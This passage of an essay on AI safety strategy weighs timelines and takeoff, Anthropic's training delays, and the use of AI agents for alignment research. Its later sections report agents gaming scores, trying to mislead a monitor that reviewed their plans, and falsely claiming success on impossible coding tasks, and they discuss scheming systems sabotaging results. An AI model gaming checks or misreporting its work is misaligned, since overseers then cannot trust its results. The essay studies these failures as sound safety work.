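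Lifland and colleagues forecast short timelines and a fast takeoff, the combination that Forethought would expect. At the upper end of their range, AI that replaces the best researchers and AI that beats top experts would both probably arrive before 2028, so takeoff could be well under way within months. One group's forecast can't confirm that short timelines and fast takeoff go together, but anyone who adopts its dates and still assumes a four-year takeoff is combining two views of how AI progress works and should be able to explain why.

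### Four combinations

The next table is inferred from these arguments and the payoff lags in earlier sections. Nobody has measured how much value each kind of work gains or loses.

| Timelines and takeoff | Work that gains value | Work that loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Short, fast | Safeguards that are nearly finished, agreements that can take effect at once, demonstrations for developers now | Courses for beginners, new laws, theory that is useless until complete |
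| Short, slow | Recruiting experienced people, plans for governments to use after a warning, research on dangerous systems as they appear | Safeguards that companies will build anyway, theory that needs decades |
| Long, fast | Theory and safeguards that don't depend on one design, treaties and ways to verify them, training people well in advance | Tools for today's models, plans to learn about the danger as it develops |
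| Long, slow | Field-building, flexible institutions, savings | Most direct work on today's models, demonstrations with today's models |

For the reasons Forethought gives, the first and last rows are more likely than the middle two. The middle rows still matter because the obvious strategy for each timeline does badly in them. A funder who saves money because they expect AI to arrive late, with years of warning, could be unprepared for a late but sudden takeoff. A researcher with short timelines who stops all recruiting could spend a four-year takeoff with too few colleagues.

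Someone who can't decide between the rows might look for work that helps in several. For example, ways to verify an international slowdown are useful in the first row if they are ready, can form part of a government's plan in the second, and benefit from the extra preparation time in the third. Even in the last row, someone has to build them eventually.

### Slowing takeoff on purpose

Companies and governments can also try to slow takeoff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in September, and on 30 November he announced that the company was delaying its next model (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

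In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei explaining why Anthropic postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

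Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much shorter median delay to dangerous capabilities, only two to three days, though he thinks the AI Futures Project's model slightly underestimates it. Anthropic did not stop its other research. The estimate doesn't measure what the company achieves with the six weeks. If its engineers make the weights much harder to steal, the six weeks could be worthwhile even if they barely delay dangerous capabilities.

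Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company would not be allowed to use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so its results are not independent of Lifland's. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stricter measure, a cap on the share of computing power that companies use for research on more capable AI.

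| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for AI that can replace the best researchers, 4 weeks for AI that beats top experts, 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months for AI that can replace the best researchers, 3.5–5 months for AI that beats top experts |
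| 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

Waiting periods delay later milestones more than earlier ones, so they lengthen takeoff as well as postponing it. A 14-day wait widens the gap between AI that replaces researchers and AI that beats top experts by roughly two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait widens it by one and a half to three months. If work during takeoff is worth ten times as much as work now, three extra months then would be worth two and a half years of extra preparation now. The gain is limited because, as Gould and Bostock point out, companies continue their research during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland also generously assumed that companies would apply the wait to every small improvement in their models.

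Critics think these measures are far too weak. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would require an international agreement because the United States isn't that far ahead of China.

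Slowing down at the wrong time could also make takeoff faster. Christiano has argued that if developers hold back a useful technique, people will underestimate AI for longer, and progress will be more abrupt when they realise their mistake. The Conjecture essay replies that nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang from discovering new capabilities, so developers who try to use up an overhang will also bring dangerous AI closer. It notes that for a few years only a small group knew that models do better when they reason step by step. Companies started training models to do this once the idea became public.

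Christiano's comment suggests a way to weigh the two effects. In his example, a year lost now and half a year gained later cancel out if later time is twice as valuable. If later time is ten times as valuable, a pause that adds a year of preparation does net harm when it shortens takeoff by more than about five weeks. A pause in training might shorten it that much if companies keep buying chips. A waiting period or a cap on computing power that stays in force throughout takeoff carries less of this risk, because companies can't make up the lost time as soon as takeoff begins.

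The value of a delay also depends on what people are prepared to do with it. Larsen and Dean think the year gained from their cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up a more lasting policy. A year is just long enough to bring a new law into force at California's pace, but at New York's pace, legislators would need to be nearly halfway through the process when the delay began.

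## What changes when AI systems do the research

A year of delay is worth more if AI systems can do much of the alignment research during it. Hobbhahn's plan depends on this, since he wants companies to use the first trustworthy AI researcher for safety work. If AI systems will soon do most of the research, someone who spends 2027 on work that an AI system could do in a week in 2028 gets the result only about a year sooner. That person might do more good by preparing what the AI systems will need: methods for checking their research, clearly stated problems, software for running experiments, computing power, and people who can direct the work and judge the results.

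Suppose a project is worth 1 if somebody finishes it in time, and there is a probability *p* that AI systems would otherwise do so. A researcher who does the project now adds only 1 − *p*. Developing a checking method that makes two more AI-run projects usable would instead add 2*p*, because the method is useful only if the AI labour arrives in time. The method is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above one in three. With *p* at 70%, the method is worth 1.4 and the project 0.3, while with *p* at 10%, the method is worth 0.2 and the project 0.9.

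These values are invented, and they leave out any benefit from having the project's result early. Some work can't wait, whatever *p* is. For example, a monitor for the AI systems doing the research has to exist before they start.

### How much research AI systems already do

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's new staff carry out tasks that somebody else has specified, more experienced staff receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. Claude has moved quickly into the first two kinds of work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026). The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

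For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside team from METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lifland and colleagues took the twofold acceleration in their forecast from this assessment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. According to a summary by Globaia, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

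Research also takes judgment about which experiments to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of this judgment at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) was a more controlled test, with eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits and designed their experiments without AI help. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Its runs cost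 $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only about every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no component new to the literature in any of them. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the test doesn't show that people are more inventive than the models.

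The experts were better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied from run to run and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test whether models can choose which problem to work on.

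### AI systems as alignment researchers

Two experiments at Anthropic tested Claude on alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model with guidance only from a weaker one, which resembles the problem people will face when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. On their scale, 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

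The agents' methods didn't always work in new settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on new kinds of data. One worked on both mathematics and code, but the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways the team hadn't predicted. For example, on questions with two possible answers, they submitted each answer in turn and used the change in their score to work out which was right.

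In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known failures to fix in small open models, including deception, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For all ten, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on larger models. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

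That comparison favours the agents. The human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the same ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, close to the 72% that the released model scored after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on that kind of audit, so the true gap may be wider.

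A less successful project shows how much these results depend on a well-defined task. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (January 2026) describes four attempts to have AI systems go from an idea to a finished paper. Three failed early. The fourth, on AI safety, produced a paper about why a plausible detection method doesn't work.

Human guidance may add little once people have defined success, but a good deal while they are still defining it. Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference, whereas *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) reports that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in forming ideas. The findings probably differ because the tasks did. Chen and colleagues had already chosen the tests, so their agents only had to find methods that scored well, while *Aligning Autoresearch* is about creating new tests.

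### Checking the results

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that handing alignment research to AI systems could end in disaster even if the systems aren't scheming. They reason that capability researchers can train a model, measure what it can do and try again, but alignment researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to cause serious harm to see whether it would. Alignment researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it reveals. If those judgments are systematically wrong, an AI system that learns from people's approval will tend to make the mistakes people don't notice.

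AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to, and can produce more papers than reviewers have time to read. Some errors are already common. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave their own models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

They also worry about how people combine results. Suppose a company initially thinks a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten AI-written papers then each double the odds that the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the risk of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rely on one assumption, and there is still a 10% chance that it is wrong and the papers are worthless, the risk is about 5%. Another hundred papers based on the same assumption would hardly change that.

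Wen and colleagues have a partial answer. They spent far less time verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to find them. Researchers can also keep some tests hidden from the agents, as Chen and colleagues did, to catch methods that only appear to work. But this helps only when someone can score the answer. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and Wen and colleagues expect that if researchers reward only good scores, agents will produce ideas that people can't easily verify.

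Checking also limits how much AI can speed up research. Call *h* the share of research time that goes on work only people can do, and *a* the speed of AI systems on the rest, relative to people. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *a*).

| Share only people can do | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |

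If people have to do a quarter of the work, making AI systems 100 times as fast instead of ten raises the overall speed-up only from 3.1 times to 3.9 times. Reducing the human share to 10% then raises the overall speed-up to 9.2 times. Once AI systems are fast, a better checking method that reduces human work can therefore help more than a faster model.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to develop such methods. Researchers could break a hard question into parts that people can judge, or test whether AI systems trained on questions with known answers also do well on harder ones. One team could hide errors in a set of papers while another tries to find them with AI help. Current agents can't do this checking alone, because *Aligning Autoresearch* found them too poor at locating cheating in research.

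### Untrustworthy agents and competing uses

An AI system might also do bad research on purpose. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 attempts by their agents and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. This is only mildly reassuring, because the monitor may have missed some cases and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A scheming system could do honest work for months and then sabotage a crucial result.

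Supporters of automation can reply that companies can use an agent's work without trusting the agent completely. Companies can restrict its access, have another model read its code, and keep the test data out of its reach. Chen and colleagues did all three. It would therefore be especially useful to find out how well these precautions work against a capable system that is trying to defeat them before companies rely on AI researchers.

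Companies may also prefer to use AI labour for capability research. Suppose a company has 20 safety researchers and 80 capability researchers, and AI systems add the equivalent of another 1,000. If the company assigns 50 of these to safety and the rest to capabilities, safety labour grows 3.5-fold and capability labour nearly 13-fold. The company would do more safety research each month, but much less for each step forward in capabilities.

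Alignment might fall behind capability even if research labour were divided equally between them. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly as the remaining failures become harder to observe. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so an experiment that now takes 30 minutes of training could take far longer.

Companies have commercial reasons to use AI labour on the failures that customers notice, which are also the easiest to measure. Work on subtler failures is more likely to need outside funding or a prior commitment from the company. Persuading companies to reserve computing power for safety research is indirect work, and it has to succeed before the AI labour becomes available.

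### What researchers can leave for later

| Work | Evidence from 2026 | Can it wait for AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a method that good tests can score | Agents beat researchers' initial ideas within hours | Usually |
| Designing experiments on a fixed problem | The best model used computing time more efficiently than experts | Usually, if people check the results |
| Creating tests for alignment failures | People still matter, especially for ideas | No |
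| Deciding whether a result is real | Models rarely repeat experiments and are poor at locating cheating | No |
| Judging whether a model is safe overall | Nobody has a reliable way to score the answer | No |
| Building safeguards for AI researchers | Agents already cheat occasionally | No |

Some of the fastest direct work is also the first that AI systems can do. If an engineer spends six months raising a model's score on a public test of sycophancy, an agent may soon be able to do most of the same work in a weekend. The engineer could instead spend those months writing several different tests for a failure that has none. In the August experiment, agents with only one test didn't find methods that generalised, so a varied set of tests may be worth much more than a single good one.

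The software that runs the agents also affects their performance. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading one another's results, the agents achieved 17% of the possible improvement on sycophancy, down from 23%. Removing the initial literature review lowered the figure from 29% to 21%. Each comparison used only one run, so the size of the effects is uncertain, but both features take little effort to provide.

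If alignment research by AI systems proves unreliable, a researcher who postponed ordinary work will regret it. This is a reason to reduce effort on ordinary work rather than stop it, as Ord's method for dividing effort does.

### Training beginners or recruiting judges

Beginners usually start with tasks that someone else has specified, and AI systems are taking over those tasks first. Chen and colleagues estimate that one of their agents costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it uses for training, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. If AI labour becomes plentiful in early 2028, a beginner who starts now and needs three years of training will be ready nearly two years later. An experienced scientist who needs three months to learn the subject could help check the first results.

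This makes recruiting experienced people more attractive, though not everyone with experience will be a good judge. The 28 researchers in the August experiment had all written a paper on one of the failures, and their ideas still didn't help the agents. But Chen and colleagues tested only the researchers' ability to propose methods. Someone who can't improve on an agent's idea may still notice that the agent's experiment doesn't support its conclusion. Recruiters might therefore look for people who are good at finding errors, such as statisticians and careful experimentalists, including some who have never worked on AI.

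There is still a case for training beginners, because people usually learn to judge research by doing it, and the field will need new reviewers if timelines are long or takeoff is slow. Training programmes could have students repeat AI-run experiments and search for planted mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how well non-experts can solve research problems with AI assistance. If non-experts do well, beginners might become useful much sooner than the usual training time suggests.

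### Handing over unfinished theory

Nesov suggested that AI systems could take over an unfinished research agenda. Whether they could depends on what the agenda is missing. If it is missing the proof of an exact conjecture, AI systems can search for one and somebody can check it. But nobody has a dependable way to score an answer when the theorist is still looking for the right definition of an agent's goals.

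Suppose a 20-year research programme consists of 16 years of proofs and other routine steps, and four years of steps that need human judgment. If AI systems did the routine steps ten times as fast, the programme would take 5.6 years. A theorist who spends the next three years on routine steps would shorten those 5.6 years by only about four months, while one who spends them on the judgment steps would shorten them by three years. Theorists should therefore settle the definitions and choose the questions first, where the order of the steps allows, and leave the proofs for later.

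Hobbhahn's idea of writing a hundred project proposals for AI systems has weaker support. Wen and colleagues found that agents did much worse when given a large set of specific ideas written in advance than when given loosely described directions, because they wasted time on many ideas that sounded good but didn't work. Claude had written those ideas, so better human ones might help more, but the human ideas in the August experiment didn't help either. On problems that someone can score, it seems more useful to specify what a solution would look like than how to find it. Theory may be different, since a good framework can determine which questions people ask.

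Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would test the hand-over directly. Researchers would give AI systems the notes, code and meeting records from the first part of a finished project, then compare how well the systems and human researchers continue it. In the meantime, theorists can make a hand-over easier by recording what they tried and why it failed. Published papers usually leave this out, and a successor without it would have to repeat the same mistakes.

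### Spending money on AI labour

Forethought points out that large sums are hard to spend quickly because skilled people are scarce, and that AI labour would ease this shortage. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled copies as the available computing power allows, without having to recruit them.

At $150 an hour, $1 billion would pay for about 3,300 full-time researchers for a year, three times as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. The agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment cost about $22 an hour, including the chips, so the same money would keep about 5,200 of them running day and night for a year. But if every 20 hours of agent work needed one hour of expert review, the funder would also need about 1,100 full-time reviewers, roughly as many people as McAleese counted. A method that cut review to one hour for every 100 hours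 of agent work would reduce the number of reviewers to fewer than 230.

If AI systems will be able to do the research, funders have a stronger case for saving some money until then, but only if they will have time to spend it. Forethought expects little time to use human-level AI labour before superintelligence arrives if companies automate AI research by the end of 2027, and more if takeoff is later and slower. Spending $1 billion in three months instead of a year would take four times as many agents and reviewers at once. Research on the most advanced models would also need the cooperation of the companies that own them. A funder who expects an early, fast takeoff should therefore spend more now on tests, reviewers and agreements for access to computing power, since money alone may not buy them in time.
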